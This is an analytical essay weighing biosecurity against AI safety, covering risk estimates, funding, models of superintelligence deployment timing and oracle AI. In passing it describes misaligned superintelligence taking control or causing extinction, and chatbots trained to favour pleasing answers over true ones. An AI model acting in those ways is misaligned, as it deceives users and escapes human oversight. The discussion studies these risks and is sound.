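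In the forum post *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, Eevee (2022) asked whether AI was a greater danger than others such as engineered pandemics. One reply ranked the dangers by period, with nuclear war first for the next three years, AI first for years 4 to 20, and either AI or man-made pandemics first for years 21 to 50. Its writer thought the world was perhaps a little closer to transformative AI than to viruses that could cause extinction, but was very unsure. AI seemed most dangerous to the writer if it came quickly, before people had worked out how to control it, while the biological threat would grow gradually as more people gained the ability to make viruses. For years 51 to 100 the writer named only "unknown unknown risks", arguing that nobody fifty years ago could have listed today's dangers, which is a fair reason to be cautious about any estimate that covers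 a whole century.

The arrival date of a safe superintelligence matters to a donor because it might end biological risk, leaving biosecurity work to prevent only earlier catastrophes. If it did so in ten years, the chance of a biological existential catastrophe before then, at Ord's average rate, would be 1 − (29/30)<sup>10/100</sup>, or about 0.34 percent. The table repeats the calculation for a later date and assumes that the AI itself still carries Ord's 10 percent risk.

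| When AI ends biological risk | Chance of a biological existential catastrophe before then (own arithmetic) | Break-even ratio (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Not within the century | 3.3% | 3.2 |
| In 32 years | 1.1% | 10 |
| In 10 years | 0.34% | 33 |

The middle row reflects a delay that Ord describes. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would outshine other applicants for any entry-level job but lack a senior employee's experience and working relationships. He thinks closing that gap might take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Twenty years after his median date of 2038 is 2058, which is 32 years from now. Public health may well have a long delay, because it depends on factories, hospitals and public trust as well as good ideas.

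AI could also make the years before its arrival more dangerous. If it multiplied the yearly biological risk by ten, the risk over the next ten years would be 3.3 percent, the same as Ord's estimate for a century, and the break-even ratio would fall back to 3.2. A tenfold increase is twice the increase that the surveyed experts expected in the risk of large outbreaks, even if AI matched top virologists.

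The average rate may also overstate or understate the risk in the early years. If nobody can make an extinction-level pathogen for another decade, the risk before an early superintelligence is lower than 0.34 percent. But Ord may have reached 1 in 30 by assuming that AI would end the danger partway through the century. In that case he must think the early years are riskier than the average suggests, and the table discounts biological work a second time for an effect his estimate already includes.

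The ratio changes tenfold with a date that nobody can predict, so a donor who treats one date as certain is taking a large gamble. Ord makes this point with a volcano near a town. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others think it could take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava later. Ord thinks neither a minister nor a charity may pick whichever date is most convenient. He wants different people to specialise in different time horizons to cover the range between them. He accepts that work aimed at an early arrival has some advantages, since it is more concrete, more neglected and deals with the period when society is least prepared. But he rejects the advice to take up only projects that produce results within a year or two.

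### Money and people

AI safety now has far more money and staff than the part of biosecurity that deals with existential risk. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in September 2025, 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. The 2025 count leaves out researchers who do similar work outside known AI safety organisations, and one academic reader thought the true figure was significantly higher. Another reader found that the analysis had overcounted the reader's own institute, listing 25 people when perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant questions.

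*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* gives the matching figure for biology as about 160 people working full-time on engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria as threats to humanity's future. It does not show where that number comes from.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main private funders of AI safety. Their grants for 2025 total about $566 million, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The amounts expected for 2026 total about $1.85 billion. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give to others on the list. Some of the 2026 money may also go to biosecurity, because the total includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks in general and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme includes protection against biological threats. Without those two funders, the total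 still rises from about $157 million to about $600 million, although the bulletin has no 2025 figure for two of the remaining funders.

Whether biosecurity looks well funded depends on what one counts. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy?*, from about early 2024, put private giving at roughly $1 billion a year, with a range of $780 million to $1.6 billion. The largest donors were the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, and most of the money went to vaccines, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause illness. About 4 percent, or $40 million, went to the priorities of people concerned with existential risk. The US government alone spent $24.3 billion on biosecurity in 2023. These figures came from no more than 40 hours' work, and their author expected them to be right only within a factor of two or three, or about five given uncertainty about what counts as biosecurity.

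AI safety received about 14 times as much private money as existential biosecurity by the narrow count. By the broad count, biosecurity received more private money than AI safety in 2025, and much more government money. One reader defended the broad count, arguing that vaccine research and stronger health systems also protect against the worst pandemics. The reply was that these measures do less against the most unusual threats, for which prevention may matter more. Both points seem right, so the fair figure lies between the two counts.

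Changes in government spending can easily outweigh philanthropy. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* reports that the US budget proposal for 2026 would have cut $361 million from BARDA, the federal agency that funds the development of medicines and vaccines for health emergencies. That is nine times the $40 million a year from donors concerned with existential risk. According to the same article, three new biosecurity companies had raised $49 million between them, but it was unclear who would pay for their products if governments did not. Hiring continues on a small scale. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) announces two new members of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team and three senior appointments at another organisation's policy unit.

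Neglect matters because the first people in a field usually take on the most useful work. Suppose every doubling of resources, in either field, removes the same proportion of that field's risk. An extra dollar or worker then removes a smaller share of the risk in a larger field. AI safety has about seven times as many people as biosecurity, so one more person in biosecurity would cut biological risk by about seven times the proportion that the same person could cut from AI risk. That is above Ord's break-even ratio of 3.2, so the next person should go into biosecurity. If a safe superintelligence will end biological risk in ten years, the break-even ratio rises to 33, and the next person should go into AI safety instead. Comparing money instead of people, and counting only the $40 million, leads to the same conclusions.

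### The exchange over Cotra's advice

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Ajeya's Quick takes* that a number of generalists should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity, even though she put existential risk at about 20 to 30 percent from AI and 1 to 3 percent from biology. By generalists she meant people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, where Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 estimates of biological risk, led the biosecurity team.

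Her reasons were neglect and tractability. Biosecurity had far fewer people working on it, and it had plenty of straightforward work that could remove a good part of the danger, such as detecting new pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology. Such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. She thought the change would suit engineers and scientists, people who like problems with clear feedback, and people who were unsure whether their AI work did any good. She added that biology was not her subject and that she had relied partly on others to judge the size of the risk.

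Biosecurity has a higher break-even ratio to meet on Cotra's figures than on Ord's. The ratio is about 8 if AI risk is 20 percent and biological risk is 3 percent, and about 42 if they are 30 and 1 percent. If AI safety has seven times as many people, neglect alone falls just short of the lower ratio, and biological work would also have to be between 1.2 and 6 times as tractable. Cotra claimed that it was more tractable, and 1.2 times is not a demanding requirement, but she did not estimate the difference.

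Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, asked whether the 1 to 3 percent included biological disasters that AI helped to cause, and whether it allowed for superintelligence arriving early. Cotra believed it included people using AI to make worse weapons, but not a misaligned AI using a pathogen to take power. Defences against disease could also help in the second case, so her comparison was slightly unfair to biosecurity. The correction is small if, as Manheim argues, a superintelligence would have many other ways to take power. Cotra said Snyder-Beattie's estimate already allowed for superintelligence arriving early, so nobody should discount it for that again.

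Lifland also objected that percentages of existential risk leave out much of what is at stake with AI. People who work on it might make a good future better, prevent extreme suffering, or stop a small group from using AI to seize power. His rule of thumb was to work on whatever will do most to determine the future, especially if it may come soon. Cotra agreed that people who cared about these things and had a talent for them had a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But she said that most generalists in the field worked on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, where the comparison with biology is fairly direct. Her answer is a good one for a person choosing a job, but less satisfactory for a foundation, which can pay people to do the work Lifland had in mind.

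Thorstad replied that there was little evidence of existential risk from biology. Snyder-Beattie answered with mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk if the world were unprepared. His estimate of 1 to 3 percent is about 50 to 150 times the 0.02 percent per century that he and Millett had calculated with models based on past terrorism and wars. They had called those models conservative, so he has not contradicted himself. But the case for the higher estimate depends heavily on mirror bacteria. Anyone who expects scientists never to create them would have reason to use a lower one, and Cotra's advice would then be hard to defend on extinction risk alone.

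Hazell, in *JulianHazell's Quick takes*, seconded the recommendation, though he too said he had not thought about the question at length. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* similarly argues that the next three to five ambitious people who could work in either field should choose biology, because biosecurity has a clear plan and available funding but lacks people to run large projects. AI safety has a greater need for specialists in machine learning, communications and diplomacy. A reader answered that the case for existential risk from biology was not very compelling, perhaps because people keep the details private. The reply conceded that the case for misaligned AI was stronger, but said that most people in the field also care about lesser catastrophes.

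All of this advice is meant for the next few people to act on it. If several hundred did, biosecurity would no longer be the more neglected field, and the argument would be much weaker.

### Tractability and personal fit

The most optimistic claim about biosecurity is that protective equipment, better buildings, early detection and medicines could remove almost 95 percent of the existential risk. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* repeats this estimate without giving a calculation. Lewis is more cautious in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. He sees several ways to reduce the risk step by step, but expects no easy "silver bullets", because the problem has many causes.

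In the 2022 exchange, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called AI alignment the most valuable problem to work on, other things being equal. He thought the risk was not small, the field was extremely neglected, and a single technical solution might deal with the whole problem. He also saw reasons to expect it to be less tractable. If he is right about the single solution, AI safety work offers a very large but uncertain benefit, whereas most biological projects offer a smaller, more predictable one. The field has almost tripled in size since 2022, so his point about neglect is now weaker.

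Another participant in that exchange, weeatquince, thought people with policy skills should work on pandemics instead, because politicians were more willing to act on them and the changes needed were much clearer. Shah replied that he had deliberately left personal fit out of his ranking, and that in practice it would be a huge factor in what any individual should do. Personal fit can decide the choice of field for many people. With a break-even ratio of 3.2, someone who would be four times as effective in biosecurity should work there even if the two fields were otherwise equal. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives similar advice in *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*. It ranks biological risk below AI because biological risk is less likely to be existential and because AI will probably shape the future in other ways, but it thinks biosecurity can easily be the best choice for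 a particular person.

Biosecurity can be short of people and still have plenty of applicants for some posts. *Is biosecurity oversaturated?* repeats a rumour that technical posts in laboratories and computational biology sometimes attract 50 or more qualified candidates. If so, the person who gets such a post adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's. This is compatible with what Cotra and others say, because they want people to start and lead projects that nobody is running. Their claims are little encouragement to a newly trained biologist who hopes to join an existing laboratory.

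Some measures are worth paying for whichever danger is larger. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* recommends better protective equipment, air filtration and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. A filter works the same way whether a pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory or a weapons programme, and whether or not AI helped design it. Much of this equipment would also save lives in ordinary outbreaks, so a donor who accepts Thorstad's doubts about extinction can still support it. However, stockpiles take years to build, so they are a poor investment for anyone certain that superintelligence will arrive within a year or two.

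## Could advanced AI remove the other risks, and should it then be built sooner?

Governments and AI companies, unlike donors, can influence when superintelligence arrives. If a safe superintelligence would end the threat from engineered pathogens, they might lower the total risk by building it sooner, even if that added some risk from the AI itself.

### Which danger should come first?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked in what order humanity should want dangerous technologies to arrive. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, summarises the case for putting superintelligence first. If it comes first and goes well, humanity has only AI to survive. If it comes last, humanity must survive synthetic biology, nanotechnology and perhaps other inventions, and then AI as well. The argument for haste has three premises:

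1. Other risks accumulate for as long as the world goes without superintelligence.
2. An aligned superintelligence would end most of those risks.
3. Waiting lowers the risk from AI only slowly.

The argument also assumes that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence. Bostrom made this assumption explicit in his 2002 paper, writing that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever it did, and that getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them (passage quoted at length in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). If people could do without superintelligence permanently, building it would add an avoidable danger.

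McAleese combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other risky new technologies into an existential risk of about 8 percent a century. Suppose the AI risk is 10 percent no matter when superintelligence arrives. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 90 percent if AI comes first, and 0.92 × 0.9, or 83 percent, if it comes after a century of the other risks. Waiting would be the better choice only if a century of safety work cut the AI risk to less than 2.2 percent.

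By 2014 Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI. McAleese adds that rushing to build superintelligence first would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, which could cancel the benefit or raise the total risk.

### The best moment to deploy

A simple model from 2021 makes the trade-off exact. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as minimalist. Humanity faces a constant hazard rate *d* from everything other than AI, so its chance of surviving for *t* years is e<sup>−*dt*</sup>. It can deploy a superintelligence whenever it likes. With probability *r* the system is misaligned and causes extinction. Otherwise it ends all the other risks for good. The chance of success is therefore

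e<sup>−*dt*</sup> × (1 − *r*).

Suppose safety work makes *r* fall at a rate *k*, so that *r* = *r*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*kt*</sup>, where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the risk today. For people who have survived so far, waiting a little longer raises the chance of success at a rate of *kr* a year, because the AI becomes safer, and lowers it at a rate of *d*(1 − *r*), because something else may destroy them first. They should wait as long as the gain is larger. The best moment to deploy comes when the two are equal:

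*kr* = *d*(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = *d* ÷ (*k* + *d*).

In the table, *k* is 0.1, which means about a tenth of the remaining AI risk disappears each year. The assumed starting AI risk is 10 percent, so deploying at once would give a 90 percent chance of success in every row.

| Background hazard | Hazard per year (*d*) | AI risk at the best moment | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
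| Engineered pandemics, from Ord's estimate | 0.034% | 0.34% | 34 years | 98.5% |
| All risky new technologies except AI, from McAleese's total | 0.083% | 0.83% | 25 years | 97.1% |
| An invented low figure | 0.1% | 1% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| An invented high figure | 1% | 9.1% | 1 year | 90.0% |

If Ord's estimate is right, the threat from engineered pandemics is a poor reason to build advanced AI sooner. An AI risk of 9 percent would be acceptable only if the other dangers reached 1 percent a year, or about 63 percent over a century. Ord's estimate for all risks together, including AI, is much lower, at 1 in 6.

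Some prominent estimates of AI risk are well above these levels. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go very badly, which may cover more than extinction. None of these estimates is for a superintelligence deployed today, but if that risk were 20 percent, reducing it to 1 percent at the rate in the table would take 30 years.

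The rate of safety progress matters as much as the background hazard. With Ord's pandemic figure as the background hazard, the best time to deploy would be when AI risk is 3.3 percent instead of 0.34 percent if safety work removed only about 1 percent of the remaining risk each year. If safety work achieved nothing, deploying at once would be best even at a 99 percent risk of extinction. This result comes from assuming that the background hazard never falls, which means humanity is certain to die out eventually if it never deploys, so any chance of survival is better. If people can make the world safer by other means, waiting is more attractive than it is in the model.

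The model also shows why a government might accept far more AI risk than humanity should. Suppose it puts the yearly chance of human extinction from other causes at 0.1 percent, and the yearly chance of its own destruction in a war at 1 percent. It should wait until the AI risk falls to 1 percent if its goal is to protect humanity, but should deploy at 9 percent if its goal is its own survival.

Safety research could then backfire. This government would wait if the AI risk were 15 percent, but would deploy if researchers published a technique that lowered the risk to 8 percent, which is still eight times what humanity should accept. The technique would still help if the government or a rival was going to deploy anyway.

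### The cost of waiting a year

McAleese estimated what humanity would gain and lose by delaying superintelligence for a year. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Alignment research might lower this by about one percentage point a year. By Ord's figures, natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics together add about 0.003 percent a year, so the gain from waiting is about 300 times the loss.

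McAleese thinks that, considering state risks alone, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much added danger. But a risk of 0.003 percent a year adds up to about 3 percent over that time, close to Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics this century, so the delay would add real danger.

Risks from new technologies make a stronger case for building superintelligence sooner. Their combined risk of 8 percent a century averages 0.08 percent a year, about a twelfth of the gain from waiting. But these are largely step risks, so they may not be spread evenly over the century. If the whole 8 percent fell within one decade, it would average about 0.8 percent a year, and delaying superintelligence through that decade would add nearly as much risk as it removed.

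The 50 percent starting risk, the gain of one percentage point a year and the assumption of steady progress are all guesses. McAleese notes that this rate of gain means assuming alignment would take about 50 years to solve. The defence of such rough numbers is that existential risks differ by orders of magnitude, so an estimate need only be roughly right. This works well for state risks, where the estimated gain from waiting would have to be 300 times too high to change the conclusion. It is much weaker for new technologies, where the margin is at most a factor of twelve and may nearly disappear if several of them arrive together.

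The assumption of steady progress matters most when little AI risk is left. If every year of work removes one percentage point of risk, the last year is as valuable as the first, and it is worth waiting until almost no risk is left. In the deployment model, by contrast, a year's work removes about one point when the AI risk is 10 percent but only a tenth of a point when it is 1 percent. McAleese also expects diminishing returns at some stage, and so does not favour delaying superintelligence for centuries once new technologies are included in the calculation.

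A delay could have side effects too. If computer hardware kept improving, more organisations could afford to build a superintelligence once the delay ended, including some too small to have a safety team. Relations between the great powers might also get worse, making agreement on AI harder. But McAleese thinks genetic engineering might eventually produce much more intelligent people, who could be better at solving alignment. They would probably speed up AI as well, so this isn't a clear benefit of waiting.

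### Would AI reduce biological risk?

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that biological risk would rise in the years before superintelligence arrives. It ranks synthetic biology as the largest extinction risk after AI and accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI could end that risk. But AI would first speed up biological research in general, so people would sooner have the knowledge needed to make an extinction-level pathogen. This would happen even if every AI refused every dangerous request, because people could still learn from the progress of science as a whole.

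The writer believes that nobody can make such a pathogen today, and that without AI people would probably learn how within a century. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, they might be able to make one by 2036. The uplift studies described earlier do not settle whether this would happen, because they measure how much AI helps particular users rather than how faster science affects everyone.

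Faster research does not by itself raise the total risk. If the same discoveries carry the same danger, a hundred years of risk is squeezed into ten, and the writer accepts that AI scientists might even create less risk per discovery. The worry is that people would have a tenth of the time to notice a danger, agree on rules and build defences.

One reader replied that the writer assumes AI will speed up biology but not the institutions that manage it. Regulators could use AI too, but some protective work has delays that intelligence alone does not remove. Bostrom makes this point about medicine, where new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach people worldwide.

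In the deployment model, the acceptable AI risk depends on the ratio of *d* to *k*. Suppose AI makes Ord's yearly pandemic risk ten times higher but also makes alignment research ten times faster. It is still best to deploy when the AI risk has fallen to 0.34 percent, but reaching that point takes 3.4 years instead of 34. If AI raises the pandemic risk tenfold without speeding up alignment research, the acceptable AI risk rises to 3.3 percent. A careless race could therefore create an emergency that seems to justify deploying a dangerous system.

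The risk from engineered pathogens is highest between the arrival of the first AI that greatly speeds up biology and that of a superintelligence that could stop every attack. Shortening this period would reduce the biological risk but leave less time for alignment. If the biological risk per year were ten times Ord's average, cutting the period from ten years to five would lower the total from 3.3 to 1.7 percent. With an AI risk of 10 percent, this would be worth doing only if the rush raised the AI risk by less than about 1.5 percentage points.

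Starting that period earlier is harder to justify. Bringing the whole sequence forward by ten years would spare humanity ten years of ordinary biological risk, or about 0.34 percent by Ord's average. It would also remove ten years of alignment research, which McAleese guesses would reduce risk by ten percentage points. Even if that guess were ten times too high, the loss would be about three times the gain.

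Wider knowledge has not led to more attacks so far. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, and Transformer notes that attacks have remained extremely rare even though far more people have advanced training than 25 years ago. This is good evidence that few biologists want to cause mass death, but weaker evidence about extinction, because in the writer's view none of those biologists could have caused it. Another reader disagreed, guessing that some states have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but have never wanted to. If so, new knowledge matters mainly because it could reach small groups with different motives.

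Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence would shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences against it. Nielsen answers with a more general objection, that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. An aligned superintelligence that refused to help attackers would avoid this problem, but only if nobody else could build or obtain one that would help them.

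### Control, and defences that do not need it

According to the 2026 post, a superintelligence could end biological risk only by taking control, because somebody could misuse advanced biology as long as people were free to use it. To rule this out, an AI would have to do all the science itself or watch everyone who did any. The post expresses doubt that humanity could then remain in charge of its future, even if an elected government controlled the AI.

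Bostrom raised a similar problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued progress will eventually produce such a technology, and that devastation will then be extremely likely unless civilisation changes fundamentally. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. McAleese cites the hypothesis to support the view that universal surveillance or much better global coordination might become necessary.

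If Bostrom is right, the pressure for such control would arise even if nobody built a superintelligence. This partly answers the post, since AI would not be the only cause of intrusive government. But the remedy is just as frightening, because a superintelligence able to prevent every attack could probably also prevent every revolt.

Nielsen points out that in 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default and regards provably beneficial surveillance as only a speculative possibility. Both views may be partly right, because surveillance could well lower the chance of an attack while raising the chance of a lasting tyranny. Its net effect would depend on who ran it and whether anyone could remove them.

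The best reply to the post is that some defences protect people without watching them. A reader suggested active air filtering and monitoring sewage for new pathogens. Another reader proposed steering AI towards defence through the data developers train it on and the uses governments choose for it. Monitoring systems could be limited to biological hazards in ways outsiders could verify, with checks on the people who ran them. That reader thought such measures could provide a lot of time, though not an unlimited amount.

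None of these defences needs a superintelligence, so they weaken the argument for building one sooner as well as the fear of total control. But air filters would do little against a mirror bacterium that spread through soil and destroyed crops, and the reader who suggested them thought defenders might have to protect the world's whole ecosystem. Such threats may require restricting some research, though stopping a few laboratories from building mirror life would still be far less intrusive than watching the entire population.

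Whether humanity needs complete safety also depends on the time scale. A remaining risk of 0.1 percent a century would be far below Ord's 3.3 percent, but over 100,000 years it would add up to about 63 percent. Anyone who hopes humanity will last a billion years needs more than good filters. But waiting one century would carry only a 0.1 percent risk, so people could use that time to work out what further protection they wanted before building a superintelligence to provide it.

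### Counting only the people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper is much more favourable to haste because he looks for the date for building superintelligence that would give people alive today the longest and best lives, rather than the date that would minimise existential risk. He leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine improves radically.

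The simplest version of his argument compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching one. People have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching raises life expectancy as long as

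(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

People could also launch later, when the system is safer. The best date then follows a rule much like the one in the deployment model, with ordinary deaths taking the place of extinction. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be today's death rate of 1/40 a year and *m*<sub>1</sub> the later rate of 1/1,400. Bostrom's formula for the launch date means that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

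(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*).

With *k* at 0.1, this is about 19 percent, more than 20 times the 0.83 percent that the danger from other new technologies would justify. It is higher mainly because deaths from cancer, heart disease and old age now count as reasons to hurry. If safety work made no progress, the limit would return to 97 percent.

Bostrom then considers that people may care less about years in the distant future, value a better life as well as a longer one, or dislike gambling with the years they already expect. Accounting for these preferences usually changes the best date only slightly. Long delays are best only if the starting risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

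Bostrom usefully distinguishes the time it takes to develop a highly capable system from the time between completing it and releasing it fully. Researchers would learn most once they had the real system to study, and they could use it to help with the safety work, so a few months at that stage might be worth more than the same time earlier. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This argument does not depend on his numbers or on ignoring future people, but it does require that developers can keep the system under control while they study it and resist pressure to release it. Bostrom notes that the leading developers seem to be only a few months apart, so a company pausing alone could not wait long.

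Tests during such a pause might reveal only large dangers. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing extinction, so a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten. Such tests can usually identify a very dangerous system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Confirming that the risk was below 1 percent, as the deployment model might require, would take many more tests.

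Different people would also prefer different dates. Bostrom thinks people who are old or seriously ill should generally want an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, as should people with a low quality of life, because they have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best date for society earlier. Effective treatments for ageing that did not need superintelligence would make it later, because more people alive today could survive a longer wait.

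The calculation limits only the chance that AI kills everyone, which leaves out much of existential risk. Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97 percent. But permanent control by such an AI would still be an existential catastrophe by his own definition. He also cites his earlier result that, when future generations are counted, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

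In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström attacks the paper for leaving those generations out. Bostrom can say that he is only exploring one moral view, but Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when AI companies might use it to justify racing. This complaint is partly about the paper's influence and does not show that any calculation is wrong. Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go badly, such as driving research into secret or military projects or becoming a permanent ban.

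Häggström's objection about people's preferences is stronger. The paper mostly assumes that people want as many good years as possible for themselves. Bostrom acknowledges that people also care about one another, but argues that the effects roughly cancel out because the young care about their parents and grandparents just as the old care about the young. That answer leaves out concern for people not yet born. Häggström also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but the 97 percent limit depends on the assumption that people would take such gambles.

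Häggström finally objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. A supporter of haste could reply that people will also die during a delay, and that nobody asks for their consent either. But most of those deaths would come from old age and disease, which nobody chose to impose, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be adding a new danger for everyone, including people who would have preferred to wait.

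Bostrom and Häggström may also disagree about the risk itself. When a reader asked for the calculation behind his high estimates, Häggström answered that the problem is too complicated for an exact calculation, but that extinction looks like the default outcome of building superintelligence in the near future. In Bostrom's basic model, launching at once is best even at a 95 percent risk if safety work removes less than about 0.06 percent of the risk each year. Someone who cared about humanity's long-term survival, however, would be more likely to conclude that nobody should launch until researchers had found a better approach.

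### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Humanity can change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the other dangerous ones instead of hurrying superintelligence. McAleese recommends differential technological development, which is based on this idea, because it would allow more time for alignment while exposing people to fewer new dangers. Governments could hold back the riskiest work in AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology while funding AI safety and biosafety.

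In the deployment model, such a policy would lower *d* and raise *k*. In the table row that uses McAleese's total for new technologies, the best possible timing gives a 97.1 percent chance of success. Either halving the danger from those technologies or doubling the pace of safety work would raise this to 98.3 percent, because the best result depends only on the ratio between the two. Doing both would raise it to 99.0 percent. These gains are small compared with the 7 points lost by deploying at once, so avoiding immediate deployment matters most in this example.

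People may not be able to slow a technology that is worth a great deal of money. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a world of many independent powers probably could not prevent such a technology from being developed. He thought it more realistic to influence the pace and order of progress. Nielsen finds him too dismissive of bans, which can help even if some people break them. Public opposition never ended nuclear power, but Nielsen thinks it plausible that the opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to pursue.

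Some technologies also have a bottleneck that governments can use. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks it might take rivals more than a decade to catch up. Similar restrictions could slow AI as long as developers depend on such chips. Biology seems to have no such single supplier, so delaying mirror bacteria depends more on agreement among scientists and funders.

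It is also hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which defends a country but could also make it more willing to strike first. An attacker could also vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen still considers vaccines protective on balance, but argues that people need to review such judgements regularly and seek independent opinions from different kinds of experts.

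Superintelligence is the hardest technology to classify as protective or dangerous. Bostrom counted it as protective in 2002, but by 2024 Nielsen suspected that few people still did. Nielsen also finds it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to protect itself from other technologies. These views are compatible if people build superintelligence late enough to make it safe and prioritize protective work in the meantime.

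McAleese looks for actions that would help in a wide range of possible futures. Speeding up AI does not qualify because it could easily raise the total risk, and slowing only AI might not qualify if cheap hardware accumulated during the delay. McAleese thinks AI safety research does qualify, although it could tempt a frightened government to deploy AI too early. Biosecurity avoids that problem because a government with less to fear from pathogens has less reason to gamble on an unsafe superintelligence to protect itself.

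## What an oracle AI is, and whether it would be safe

The calculations about timing used the same level of risk for every kind of superintelligence. People have long hoped to lower that risk by building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle might tell people how to make a vaccine or where an outbreak began, but it would control no factories, bank accounts or weapons. Its safety depends on whether it would have any reason to misuse its answers.

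### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes four kinds of system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has a standing mandate to pursue a broad aim, such as ending disease. A tool is software with no goals of its own, like a calculator or a route planner.

Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ in what they are allowed to do, whereas a tool is defined by its lack of goals. An oracle could therefore be a tool, but it could also be an agent with strong preferences about the world that can act on them only by answering questions. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from the non-profit research organisation LawZero, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), each a matter of degree. Restricting a system to answering questions limits its affordances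 but not its intelligence or goal-directedness.

Real systems do not always fit these categories. A chatbot that produces only text looks like an oracle, because nothing happens until somebody reads the text. But companies train chatbots partly on whether people approve of their answers, so training favours pleasing answers as well as true ones. And if a user runs a chatbot's program without checking it, the chatbot has in effect acted through the user.

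A chatbot that runs code itself is closer to a genie. Its code could send a message, delete a file or place an order before anyone reads the reply. If the code can only do calculations, the chatbot differs little from an oracle, but the difference grows as the code gets access to other systems.

People can make an oracle more powerful without changing its software, by letting its answers trigger actions automatically. Suppose an investment fund's software sells a country's bonds whenever a forecasting system, which seems a clear case of an oracle, puts the chance of default above 10 percent. A high forecast then works as an order to sell, and the system has more power than many genies. It would have much less if a committee read the forecast, compared it with others and could ignore it.

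### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. One of his main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the user to decide whether to drive.

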